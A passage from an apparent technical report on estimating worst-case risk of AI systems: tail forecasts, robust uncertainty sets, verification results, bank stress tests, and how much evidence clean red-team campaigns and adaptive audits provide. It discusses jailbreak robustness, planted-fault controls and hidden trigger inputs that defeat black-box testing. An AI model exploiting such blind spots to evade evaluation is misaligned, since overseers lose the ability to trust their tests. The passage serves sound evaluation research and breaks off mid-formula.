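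The straight line is an assumption about the tail. In the standard theory of extremes, a number ξ describes its shape: the tail is bounded if ξ is negative, exponential if it is zero and heavy if it is positive. Jones and colleagues' line corresponds to ξ = 0. Suppose 1 query in 100 scores above some threshold, and the tester wants to know how far above it the top 1 in 100,000 will be, in units of the tail's scale:

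| Tail | ξ | Distance above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | −0.2 | 3.7 |
| Exponential | 0 | 6.9 |
| Heavy | 0.2 | 14.9 |

Ten scores are too few to choose between these, because the usual estimate of ξ from ten values has a standard error of roughly 0.3, which is larger than the differences in the table. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns about false positives in such estimates and proposes checks to catch them.

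The sample must also include the riskiest kinds of query. Suppose one such kind makes up 1 in 20,000 queries. A sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of missing it, while a deployment of 100,000 would include it about five times. If the sample misses it, the line describes only the other queries, and the forecast can be much too low even though the tester sampled from the right distribution.

Later tests give mixed results. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst-case risk on unseen queries accurately, but their test was fairly easy. The unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the sample, and because they split the reworded requests at random, nearly every original request would have had versions in both sets.

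Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Jones and colleagues' forecasting method on eleven models. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest risk for every model. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others. The forecast covered only about eight times as many prompts as the sample, and both sets came from the same random split, so a change in what users asked can't explain the error.

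Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its riskiest scores fall closer to the line. In their two main experiments, a password-guarding game and a simulated maze with traps, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of about 60 and 14. The training compares forecasts with results on a larger set of inputs, so a developer would still need examples of the rare, risky inputs.

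## Worst-case analysis over an uncertainty set

The online shop's owner could know the agent's failure rate exactly and still have no idea how much money a single conversation might cost. To find out, a tester first decides which scenarios to consider. Together they form the uncertainty set, U. The tester then gives each scenario x a loss, L(x), and looks for the largest:

worst loss = max L(x) over all x in U

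Suppose the agent grants a wrongful refund in 1 out of 10,000 conversations, the average wrongful refund is $50, and the shop's most expensive product costs $3,000. The average loss is half a cent per conversation, the probability of losing anything is 0.01%, and the worst loss could be $3,000.

The worst loss depends on which scenarios are in the set, but unlike the average and the probability, it doesn't depend on how often customers enter each one. If ten times as many customers tried to cheat, the average loss would rise, but the worst loss would still be $3,000. If the owner added conversations about several orders at once, the worst loss could be much higher.

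If a system behaves partly at random, the tester must also decide how to treat that randomness. A language model gives almost every possible response some tiny probability, so the worst possible response to any message is usually terrible. The tester can avoid this problem by defining L(x) as the average loss in scenario x, or as the system's failure probability f(x), and looking for the scenario where L(x) is highest.

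### Common uncertainty sets

Much of the theory comes from robust optimization, the mathematical study of decisions that work in every scenario in a set. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) surveys the main kinds of set. An example shows how they differ. A builder lays 100 planks end to end, each of which may be up to 1 mm too long or too short, and wants to know how much too long the row could be.

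An interval set, or box, allows each plank to take any length in its range, regardless of the others. The worst row is then 100 mm too long. Building a box requires knowing only the range of each factor. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) describes a box that contains the full ranges as the most robust choice, and offers smaller sets for cases where the box is too pessimistic.

An ellipsoid leaves out combinations in which many factors are extreme at once. For the planks, the rule could be that the squared errors, in millimetres, add up to at most Ω². With Ω = 3, the worst row has every plank 0.3 mm too long, for a total error of 30 mm. An ellipsoid can also reflect correlations between factors, but somebody has to estimate those correlations.

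A budget set limits how many factors can deviate at once. If at most Γ = 30 planks are off, each by up to 1 mm, the worst row is again 30 mm too long. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) uses such limits to control how much performance a designer gives up for protection.

The ellipsoid and the budget set both leave out possible rows, so the builder needs to know how likely those are. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the chance that the row is more than 30 mm too long is at most

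exp(−Ω²/2) = exp(−4.5) ≈ 1.1% for the ellipsoid

exp(−Γ²/(2 × 100)) = exp(−4.5) ≈ 1.1% for the budget set

Reducing the worst case from 100 mm to 30 mm therefore leaves a risk of at most 1.1%. But if the same saw cut all the planks and its guide was 1 mm out, the errors aren't independent and the row will be 100 mm too long. Both smaller sets depend on the assumption that large errors rarely coincide, but they do coincide in many real disasters.

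### Sets of probability distributions

A set can also contain probability distributions instead of individual scenarios. The tester then looks for the distribution with the highest average loss:

worst average loss = max Σ P(x) L(x) over all P in the set

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes its subject as a blend of two older approaches. One assumes the distribution is known exactly. The other ignores probabilities and treats every scenario in the set equally, which can make it too conservative for practical use.

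The two earlier bounds on the shop's failure rate were worst cases of this kind. One allowed scenarios to be up to c times as common in use as in the test. The other allowed 5% of traffic to be missing from the test, which makes real traffic a mixture with a small unknown part. The statistician Peter Huber studied such mixtures in the 1960s as a model of data with some contaminated observations. If the set instead contains one distribution for each group of users, the worst case is the failure rate for the worst-served group, which subgroup audits try to measure.

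Another option is to include every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. Suppose the shop knows only these two facts about its daily refund bill. The chance that the bill is at least k standard deviations above the mean is then at most

1/(1 + k²)

For k = 3, the worst-case probability is 10%, compared with 0.13% for a normal distribution. In the worst distribution, the bill is exactly three standard deviations above the mean on 10% of days and a third of a standard deviation below it on the rest. No real shop's refund bills follow this pattern. Kuhn and colleagues note that sets defined this way always include implausible distributions, which a shop with plenty of past data could safely rule out.

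With enough data, the tester can instead include every distribution within some distance of the observed one, and shrink that distance as more data comes in. If the tester measures distance with the widely used Kullback-Leibler divergence, the set contains only distributions that reweight scenarios already in the data. If the shop's sample has no gift-card orders, neither will any distribution in the set. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so its sets can include unobserved scenarios that are close to observed ones. To use it, the tester needs a sensible way to measure how far apart two conversations are, which is much harder than comparing two plank lengths.

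### Proofs and searches

Once the set is fixed, the tester still has to find the largest loss in it. A search gives a lower limit on the worst loss and a proof gives an upper limit:

largest loss found ≤ worst loss ≤ proved bound

If a search finds a wrongful refund of $180, the worst loss in the set is at least $180. Even a long, well-designed search can't rule out a larger loss elsewhere in the set. Proving an upper limit requires an argument that covers every scenario, including those nobody has tried.

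For an AI agent, that argument may rest on ordinary software around the model. Suppose the shop's payment program rejects any refund above $200 and allows only one refund per conversation. Then the shop cannot lose more than $200 in refunds in any conversation, whatever the customer writes. The search found a loss of $180, so the worst loss is between $180 and $200, even though nobody has proved anything about the language model.

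Proving something about a neural network itself is harder. For example, a tiny network might take an input x between −1 and 1 and add the outputs of two units. One unit outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and the other outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. A simple verifier computes each unit's range separately, gets 0 to 1 for both, and bounds the sum at 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never active together.

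The verifier can find this by splitting the input range in half. The first unit outputs zero when x is between −1 and 0, and the second outputs zero when x is between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 1 in each half. Real verifiers combine this splitting with better bounds on each piece, but the number of pieces can grow so fast that the verifier runs out of time.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track. It proved that no violation existed in 1,982 and found a violation in the other 1,182.

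The report also describes a harder test of image classifiers, using 10,000 small pictures for each. For every picture, the uncertainty set was a box containing all versions with each colour value changed by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per picture to prove that the classifier labels every version correctly or to find one that it gets wrong.

| Network | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Proved correct for the whole box | Undecided | Worst-case accuracy |
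|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wider version | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

The upper end of each range in the last column counts both the proved and the undecided pictures. The wider network is more accurate on unchanged pictures and has fewer proofs, but its worst-case accuracy could still be higher than the other network's. The proved share alone is not a measure of robustness, because it can be low either when a network is weaker or when it is harder to verify.

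These percentages are also averages of worst cases. The verifier looks for the worst version of each picture, and the table gives the share of pictures that pass even in that version. A proof covers every small change to one of these 10,000 pictures, but applying the percentages to pictures a user might submit depends on the 10,000 having been sampled at random.

Proofs can also be wrong. Anyone can check a claimed violation by running the network on the input, so the competition requires a program that claims a violation to prove it. Checking a claim that no violation exists is much harder, and the organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that others can check. In the main track, the fourth-placed program had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner had one such result. Rounding errors can also change the verdict for inputs very close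 to the limit.

For large language models, the gap between the evidence from attacks and the evidence from proofs is very large. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found attacks that left most of the deterministic defences they tested with nearly 0% robustness. They proved robustness only over small uncertainty sets. For a safety detector based on GPT-4o, the guarantee covered about two changes to the text on average.

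### What random draws reveal about the worst case

The largest loss found by any search, including a random sample, is a lower limit on the worst loss. A random sample also gives an upper limit on how common larger losses are, which a search guided by earlier results can't do.

Let t be the loss that a share ε of scenarios reaches or exceeds. By the same arithmetic as for a clean run of passes, the chance that N independent draws all stay below t is at most β if

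N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

With ε and β both 1%, N is 459. After that many draws, the tester can state with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios have a larger loss than the largest one seen. The same N is enough for any kind of loss and any number of factors.

Suppose the largest wrongful refund in 459 random conversations is $80. The shop can be confident that at most 1% of conversations cost more than $80, but it hasn't learned how much more those conversations could cost. If 1 conversation in 1,000 leads to a $3,000 refund, the statement about the 1% would still be true, and there is a 63% chance (0.999^459) that the sample contains none of these refunds.

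Allowing even a very small probability of failure can completely change which plan looks best. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2004) gives an extreme example in which a plan needs a million units in reserve in one scenario in a million, and none in all the others. Covering every scenario therefore requires a million units, while ignoring the rare one requires none.

Limiting the size of the excess requires an assumption about how quickly losses change from one scenario to the next. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, and every scenario in the set is within a distance r of a tested one, then

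worst loss ≤ largest loss seen + K × r

*Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* (2012) shows that, for a class of design problems, a large enough random sample can limit both the probability and the size of a violation. But covering a set closely becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. If the tester divides each factor's range into ten parts and tests every combination, twenty factors take 10^20 tests. With language, changing a single word can turn a refused refund into a granted one, so there may be no useful value of K, the bound on how quickly the outcome changes with the input.

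As with any random test, the 1% is relative to the test distribution. If a tester samples an uncertainty set uniformly, the 1% is a share of the set's volume, regardless of how often customers enter that part of the set.

### Designing a system on sampled scenarios

The figure of 459 applies when the system is finished before sampling begins. An engineer who adjusts a system until it performs well on the sampled scenarios needs more of them, because the system has been fitted to that sample. Calafiore and Campi worked out how many more are needed for convex problems, in which the quantity being minimized is a bowl-shaped function of the settings. Their method is called the scenario approach.

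Suppose the engineer chooses n settings to get the best result that satisfies a requirement in every sampled scenario. In a convex problem, at most n of the sampled scenarios determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. Now imagine N + 1 draws, with one set aside at random before the engineer starts. The solution can fail in the scenario set aside only if that scenario is one of the n or fewer that would have determined the solution for the whole sample. The average probability of failure in a new scenario is therefore at most

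n/(N + 1)

A standard inequality turns this average into a guarantee. With confidence 1 − β, the design violates the requirement in at most a share ε of scenarios if

N ≥ n/(εβ) − 1

Campi, Garatti and Prandini, in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, give a later formula that needs far fewer draws:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + n)

For three settings and a permitted violation of 1%, the difference is large:

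| Confidence | Original formula | Later formula |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 29,999 | 1,522 |
| 1 − 10^(−10) | about 3 trillion | 5,206 |

In an example from control engineering, Campi and colleagues design a device to cancel random disturbances in a machine whose exact properties are unknown. They draw 5,206 possible versions of the machine. The problem has three variables, which are two settings the engineer chooses and the highest level of remaining noise across all sampled machines. With the best settings, that level was 1.16. The theorem guarantees, with near-certain confidence, that the noise with those settings exceeds 1.16 for at most 1% of possible machines, weighted by the sampling distribution.

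A device designed for the expected machine would remove all the noise from that machine, but it leaves more noise than 1.16 for some other machines in the set. The robust settings remove less noise from the expected machine in order to limit the noise from the rest.

The theorem doesn't apply to training a large neural network, because that problem isn't convex. Even if it were, a million settings would require about 200 million scenarios for a permitted violation of 1%. It is simpler to finish the design first and then test it on newly drawn scenarios, which Calafiore and Campi also recommend as a check. If the system's loss stays below a limit set in advance in all of 459 new scenarios, the tester can again be 99% confident that the loss exceeds that limit in at most 1% of scenarios, however many settings the system has.

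### Choosing the set in bank stress tests

Regulators usually test banks against a hypothetical crisis, such as a deep recession with falling house prices. A bank may survive that crisis and still be vulnerable to another that is just as likely. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) proposes defining a region of plausible scenarios and systematically searching it for the one with the largest loss.

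They measure plausibility by the Mahalanobis distance, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between a scenario and the expected one, adjusted for correlations:

distance = √[(r − μ)ᵀ Cov⁻¹ (r − μ)]

Here r lists the values of the economic factors in the scenario, μ lists their expected values, and Cov is the matrix of their variances and covariances. If interest rates and exchange rates usually rise together, a scenario in which both rise is closer to μ than one in which they move in opposite directions. All scenarios within a chosen distance of μ form an ellipsoid.

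Earlier researchers had chosen the ellipsoid's size by the probability it contains, such as 95%. This sounds natural, but it makes the size depend on the number of factors:

| Normally distributed factors | Radius of the 95% ellipsoid, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.45 |
| 20 | 5.60 |
| 150 | 13.4 |
| 310 | 18.8 |

With many factors, some will almost always be far from their expected values, so an ellipsoid that contains 95% of scenarios has to extend further in every direction. Suppose a portfolio's losses are proportional to changes in two factors. If an analyst adds eighteen factors that have no effect on the portfolio, the same portfolio's worst loss in the 95% ellipsoid becomes about 2.3 times as large (5.60/2.45).

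Breuer analysed this effect in *Overcoming dimensional dependence of worst case scenarios and maximum loss*. In one example, two risk managers study the same bonds in ten foreign currencies. One describes interest rates with seven maturities and the other with fifteen, so they use 150 and 310 factors respectively. The second manager's worst loss is 1.4 times the first's.

Fixing the ellipsoid's radius instead of its probability keeps irrelevant factors from affecting the worst loss. But the probability that a given radius covers then depends on the number of factors. An ellipsoid with a radius of 2.45 contains 95% of scenarios when there are two normal factors, but about 0.1% when there are twenty.

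Breuer and colleagues tried their method on simulated portfolios of loans worth €1 million. Some loans were in euros and others in Swiss francs, and the borrowers were rated either B+ or the stronger BBB+. They first calculated the bank's expected profit if GDP fell by 3%, a scenario 5.42 standard deviations from the expected one. Then they searched for the worst scenario at the same distance.

| Portfolio | Expected scenario | GDP falls by 3% | Worst scenario of equal plausibility |
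|---|---|---|---|
| Francs, weaker borrowers | €16,001 | €15,950 | −€98,101 |
| Francs, stronger borrowers | €15,999 | €15,870 | −€95,591 |
| Euros, weaker borrowers | €16,000 | €14,249 | €13,291 |
| Euros, stronger borrowers | €16,000 | €15,811 | €15,626 |

For the loans in francs, the recession scenario reduces profit by less than 1%, but in the worst scenario the bank loses more than the €80,000 of capital it would have to hold under an 8% requirement. The main cause of that loss is a sharp rise in the franc, which increases what borrowers owe in euros until many of them can't pay. For the loans in euros, GDP is the most important factor, and the recession scenario comes reasonably close to the worst case.

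The search also found that, for the stronger borrowers with loans in francs, a small rise in the franc slightly increases the bank's profit because their interest payments are worth more in euros. Only a large rise causes heavy defaults. Someone choosing scenarios by hand might try a moderate rise, see profit go up, and conclude that a stronger franc is good for the bank.

Breuer and colleagues write that their approach ensures no harmful scenarios are missed, which is true only within their model and ellipsoid. If GDP followed a normal distribution, a fall of 5.42 standard deviations would happen about once in 30 million years, yet many European economies shrank by more than 3% in both 2009 and 2020. The method compares scenarios by their plausibility in the model, so it can rank them badly if the model underestimates how often large moves happen.

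More recent work at the European Central Bank replaces the ellipsoid with simulated scenarios. Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024), in *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, use a model of 19 euro area economies and about 90 banks, which make up around 70% of the sector. The model generates many scenarios from the pattern of past economic shocks and varies its uncertain parameters. Banks in the model react to the economy by changing how much they lend, which affects the economy in turn.

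The result is a distribution of outcomes for each bank, whereas the main European stress test has a single adverse scenario. Aikman and colleagues then work backwards from bad outcomes to the scenarios that produced them, a method called reverse stress testing. They can select every scenario in which a bank's core capital falls below a threshold, such as 10% of its risk-weighted assets, or they can fix a probability and select that share of scenarios, taking the ones with the worst outcomes.

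They see two weaknesses in the Mahalanobis distance. It requires a known distribution, which is hard to specify when there are many variables or when the distribution has an unusual shape, such as two peaks. It also may not match what policymakers care about. They instead rank the simulated scenarios on each outcome of interest, such as capital or lending, and combine the ranks using weights the policymaker chooses.

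Simulation makes it easier to include feedback between banks and the economy, but like any random sample, it can miss very rare scenarios, and no number of draws will produce a kind of shock that the model leaves out. This applies to Aikman and colleagues' simulations too, although they write that these ensure that no scenarios are missed. Flood and Korenko, in *Systematic Scenario Selection*, instead spread a limited number of scenarios evenly over an ellipsoid. This reduces the risk of missing large losses, though a narrow region of them could still lie between the points.

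### Pessimism and omissions

Many people object that worst-case analysis is too pessimistic. A bank that held enough capital for every conceivable crisis could hardly lend, and an agent required never to grant a wrongful refund might have to refuse all refunds. Choosing a smaller uncertainty set, as the builder did with the planks, partly answers this objection.

Bertsimas and colleagues tested how much performance such protection sacrifices, using an investment problem with ten assets and 300 months of past returns. They compared three robust methods, each with a different uncertainty set, with an exact method that minimised the probability of losing money, assuming that future returns would follow the historical pattern. Under that assumption, the exact method's probability of a loss was at most 2 or 3 percentage points lower than that of the two better robust methods.

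They then changed each return at random by up to 2%. At every level of expected return they tried, at least one of the robust methods now did better than the exact one. The third robust method had looked too cautious at first, but the changes hardly affected it. This was a single random trial, though Bertsimas and colleagues say such results are typical. Protecting against small errors in the data can therefore reduce performance only slightly, and sometimes improve it.

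Whether a worst case is pessimistic also depends on whether someone is choosing the scenario to cause a failure. Storms occur regardless of where a bridge is weakest, so engineers can reasonably take the probability of each storm into account. But someone who wants an undeserved refund will look for the agent's weakest point, and may find it even if ordinary customers never would. If an attacker is persistent, the worst scenario they can reach may be a fairly realistic forecast.

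The opposite objection is that the set leaves out variations that matter. In one verification competition benchmark, for robots that recognise objects indoors, the sets cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A proof for such a set is mathematically sound, but a robot's camera moves much further every time the robot rolls forward. The boxes in the classifier test likewise cover slight colour changes but not rotation or fog.

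Verifiers can sometimes check a safety property across the whole permitted range of states. Another benchmark in the competition requires this for nine control tasks, but each task has only two to six variables. For larger systems, defenders of worst-case analysis can reply that an explicit set at least makes omissions visible. A critic can point out that fog is missing from the list of factors and ask for a new analysis. When a tester picks scenarios by hand, it is often unclear what they considered and rejected.

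Making the set larger to include more of what matters also makes the worst case more pessimistic, so no single size will satisfy both kinds of critic. A tester can avoid depending on one choice by reporting the worst case for several sizes, as Breuer and colleagues did for their loans:

| Portfolio | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | Radius 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francs, weaker borrowers | €15,400 | −€26,084 | −€136,000 |
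| Francs, stronger borrowers | €14,855 | €13,859 | −€135,203 |
| Euros, weaker borrowers | €15,482 | €14,458 | €12,676 |
| Euros, stronger borrowers | €15,969 | €15,848 | €15,476 |

Even in the worst case, the bank would make a profit on its euro loans at any of these radii, so the choice of radius matters little for them. For its franc loans to stronger borrowers, the worst case is a slightly lower profit at a radius of 4, but at 6 it is a loss large enough to wipe out the bank's required capital.

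## What it shows when an adaptive search finds no failure

The largest loss a search finds is a lower limit on the worst loss, so a search that finds no failure shows only that the worst loss is at least zero, which the online shop's owner already knew. The owner still has good reason to trust the shop's agent more after a skilled tester has spent a week failing to break it. How much more depends on how often that tester finds failures in systems that have them.

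### Why the binomial bound doesn't apply

One of the five testers who attacked the agent gave up after 500 attempts without a failure. If those had been 500 random conversations, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate, but an adaptive search doesn't draw from a single test distribution, so there is no single failure rate to bound. If the tester decided early on that late deliveries were the agent's weak point and tried 500 variations on that complaint, other kinds of conversation went untested.

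Even when scenarios are independent, a run of passes can mislead if the tester used the results to decide when to stop. A run of 299 passes rules out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, provided the tester fixed the number 299 in advance. A tester who keeps going until the latest 299 scenarios have all passed will always get such a run eventually. With a true failure rate of 1%, this takes about 1,900 scenarios on average. If the tester then reports only the last 299, readers can't distinguish that report from one on a test whose length was fixed in advance.

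Whether a test finds a failure also depends on how strong the attacker is. The models that Jain and colleagues tested survived more battles against GPT-5.4 than against Claude Opus 4.6, but only because GPT-5.4 was the weaker attacker.

### How far a clean campaign should shift the odds

The likelihood ratio depends on the searcher. It is the probability of a result if the system is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result.

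Kaur applies this to whole campaigns. Let q1 be the probability that a campaign finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q0 the probability that it finds one in an acceptable system. After a clean campaign,

new odds of being unsafe = old odds × (1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

q0 isn't zero because an acceptable system need not be perfect. The shop's owner might be content with how rarely the agent fails in ordinary use, even though a determined searcher can make it fail.

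The table starts from even odds, a 50% chance that the system is unsafe.

| q1 (unsafe system) | q0 (acceptable system) | One clean campaign multiplies the odds by | Chance of being unsafe after one | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 10% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 36% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 40% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

If a searcher has a 0.9 probability of finding a failure in an unacceptable system and a 0.1 probability in an acceptable one, a campaign that finds none multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.85, it multiplies those odds by only 1.5, because the searcher nearly always finds a failure in either kind of system. Five such campaigns by the second searcher provide slightly less evidence than one by the first. Kaur chose these values for illustration, and they don't describe any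 real test.

The second row shows that a clean result from a searcher who misses half of all unsafe systems, but rarely finds fault with acceptable ones, is better evidence of safety than a clean result from one who finds failures in 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a tester's clean results meaningful. One way to lower q0 is to count only serious failures. An acceptable shop agent might often grant a wrongful $20 refund under pressure but almost never a $2,000 one.

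The shift in odds the owner needs depends on the stakes. Under Kaur's decision rule, if releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the owner should release the system only once the odds of its being unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. Starting from even odds, that takes three clean campaigns if each has a 0.9 chance of finding a failure in an unsafe system and a 0.1 chance in a safe one. If the chance in a safe system is 0.85, it takes twelve.

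Random testing can reach the same standard, but it needs far more scenarios when failures are rare. If an unsafe system fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%, meeting the standard takes 915 random scenarios without a failure. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes 92,097. A searcher who can distinguish unsafe systems from acceptable ones is therefore most valuable when failures are rare.

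### Counting campaigns and measuring detection rates

To combine several clean campaigns, the tester multiplies their ratios, which is valid only if the campaigns are independent. A campaign of a hundred probes still counts as one trial, because q1 and q0 already describe the whole campaign. Treating each probe as a separate trial with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1 would wrongly shift the odds by a factor of 9^100. Extra probes help only if they raise q1 enough to outweigh any rise in q0.

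Kaur says a second trial requires running the procedure again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Even then, two teams can miss the same faults. For example, q1 might be 0.9 because testers with a certain training always find nine kinds of fault out of ten and never find the tenth. If their first campaign finds nothing in an unsafe system, the system must have the tenth kind of fault, so every later campaign by similar testers will find nothing either. A second clean result would then add no evidence of safety.

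Measuring q1 requires a positive control, a system that the organisers know has the fault. The shop could make a copy of its agent, remove the instruction not to refund the same order twice, and give testers either the copy or the real agent without saying which. The share of campaigns on the altered copy that find the fault estimates q1 for that fault.

Each of these campaigns is a single trial, so a precise estimate of q1 takes many of them. If ten campaigns out of ten expose the copy, the tester can be 95% confident only that q1 is at least 0.74. If q1 is 0.74 and q0 is 0.1, a clean campaign on the real agent shifts the odds about 3.5-fold, compared with ninefold if q1 is 0.9. To show with the same confidence that q1 is at least 0.9, the tester would need 29 successful campaigns out of 29.

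AI developers routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often their tests catch these models. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much evidence a clean result provides. A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident, in which case the measured q1 is too high.

The other rate, q0, is harder to measure because it requires a system already known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on q0 when it can't be estimated. This is cautious because it understates the evidence from a clean result.

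### Audits that stay valid when the auditor adapts

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that lets an auditor choose scenarios and stop at any time while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5% or less. At each step, the auditor picks a subgroup of scenarios, such as chemistry questions, and draws one scenario from it at random. The subgroup must make up a minimum share of all scenarios (5% in the experiments). The auditor can therefore concentrate on a weak area but can't hand-pick the worst scenario in it.

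The test compares two opposing hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that every subgroup of the required size has a pass rate at or above a chosen threshold. The auditor's hypothesis is that this auditor will find a subgroup below the threshold within a fixed budget of tests, and then keep choosing failing subgroups. The system has a fault if the evidence refutes the model's hypothesis, and passes this particular audit if the evidence refutes the auditor's. The audit can also end without refuting either.

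#### The running score

The evidence against the model's hypothesis is a score that starts at 1 and changes after every test. In the simplest version, the auditor picks an alternative pass rate below the threshold, and each result multiplies the score by its probability at the alternative rate divided by its probability at the threshold. For a threshold of 0.9 and an alternative of 0.7:

pass: multiply by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78

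failure: multiply by 0.3/0.1 = 3

With four failures in eight tests, the score is

3^4 × (0.7/0.9)^4 ≈ 29.6

An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can declare a fault as soon as the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20, so this is enough. Three failures in the first three tests would also be enough, since they give a score of 27.

The method can be understood as a series of bets. The auditor starts with $1 and at each step bets everything they have on the system doing badly. If the pass rate is 0.9, the average multiplier is 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the pass rate is higher, the auditor loses money on average. When every available subgroup meets the threshold, no way of choosing subgroups or deciding when to stop can raise the auditor's average final wealth above $1. An auditor who stops at $20 then gets there at most one time in twenty, because otherwise the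 average would be above $1.

This freedom weakens the evidence. If the auditor had fixed the eight tests in advance, the chance of four or more failures at a pass rate of 0.9 would be about 0.5%. From a score of 29.6, we can conclude only that the chance of ever scoring that high at that pass rate is at most 1/29.6, or 3.4%.

#### Passing an audit

When the system keeps passing, the score falls towards zero, but a low score shows only that the auditor hasn't found a fault so far. To conclude that the system meets the required pass rate, Zhou and colleagues use a second score, which rises with each pass and falls with each failure. With a required pass rate of 0.9 and an alternative of 0.98, a pass multiplies the second score by 0.98/0.9 and a failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.1, so it takes 36 passes in a row to reach 20.

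The second score starts only at the end of the budget. With a budget of 40, the 36 passes would be tests 40 to 75, so the system couldn't pass before the 75th test.

Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can avoid this wait until the end of the test budget. An auditor who will find the fault only on the last test can have exactly the same results until then as one who will never find anything. Any rule that passes the system early for the second auditor will therefore do so just as often for the first. If the rule limits wrong passes to 5%, it can grant early passes at most 5% of the time to either auditor. An auditor who planned 40 tests and stops after 25 clean ones therefore hasn't done enough to pass the system.

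The budget should be larger where failures would be more harmful or rarer. Zhou and colleagues also suggest matching it to the number of cases a typical user might try. In their first experiment, changing the budget from 40 to 10 or 70 made little difference to how the methods compared.

#### Two experiments

For the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues took 448 difficult science questions and simulated four systems answering them. The threshold was 85%. Three systems had a fault in chemistry, with accuracies of 25–40%, 50–75% and 60–77% depending on the level of the question, and the fourth had no fault. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, and the researchers repeated it 100 times for each combination of system and method.

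The adaptive auditor used a small neural network, retrained after every answer, to predict which questions the system would get wrong. Two weaker auditors followed fixed plans. One spread its questions evenly over subjects and levels, and the other used 30 extra questions to learn where to look, then stopped learning. The adaptive auditor found the planted faults much more often. An auditor given the fault's location could prove that the fault existed in as few as 15 to 25 questions.

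The weaker auditors often passed systems that had a planted fault. An auditor who spreads questions evenly over biology, chemistry and physics asks about two thirds of them in subjects where the system does well. Zhou and colleagues note that such a pass is mathematically correct, because the system did pass that audit, but readers could easily think the system has no fault. When there was no fault, no method reported one, and the systems usually passed. The better auditors needed more questions to pass these systems, because they kept finding the areas where the system did worst.

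The second experiment used real errors. A language model had extracted information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from 81 clinical notes in 28 categories. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the threshold of 83%, but 11 categories were below the threshold and the worst was at 58%. The adaptive auditor wasn't told which categories were weak, but it learned to concentrate on them. Only an auditor that knew them in advance needed fewer notes.

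These results fit Kaur's framework. If an audit counts as finding a fault only when the first score reaches 20, q0 is at most 0.05 for any system that meets the threshold in every sizeable subgroup. The simulated systems with planted faults are positive controls, and q1 is the share of audits that exposed those faults. An audit that finds no fault shifts the odds about tenfold if q1 is 0.9, but at most 1.25-fold if q1 is 0.2.

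Zhou and colleagues also prove that for some auditors, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit, so that a pass certifies the system. This requires that the auditor be certain to eventually settle on a failing subgroup whenever one exists. Auditors who combine random sampling with a good learning method can meet that condition, but meeting it guarantees nothing about what they will find in 40 tests.

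What a pass means also depends on the minimum subgroup size. The shop's agent passes only 85% of its hard conversations, below a threshold of 90%, but these are just 1 in 2,000 of all conversations. An audit limited to subgroups of 5% or more could therefore correctly pass the agent. If auditors write scenarios instead of sampling them from records, nobody knows how common each subgroup is in use, so a pass applies only to the mix of scenarios that the auditors tend to write.

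### Faults that defeat any search

Better auditors raise q1, but some faults are almost impossible to find from outside. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers testers who see only a system's inputs and outputs. The system behaves exactly like a safe one except on trigger inputs. These inputs make up a share ε of the test distribution and a share δ of real use, and they raise the failure rate by L.

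For a passive tester, who draws n scenarios at random and estimates the failure rate in use, the average error in the worse of the two cases (safe or unsafe) is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^n

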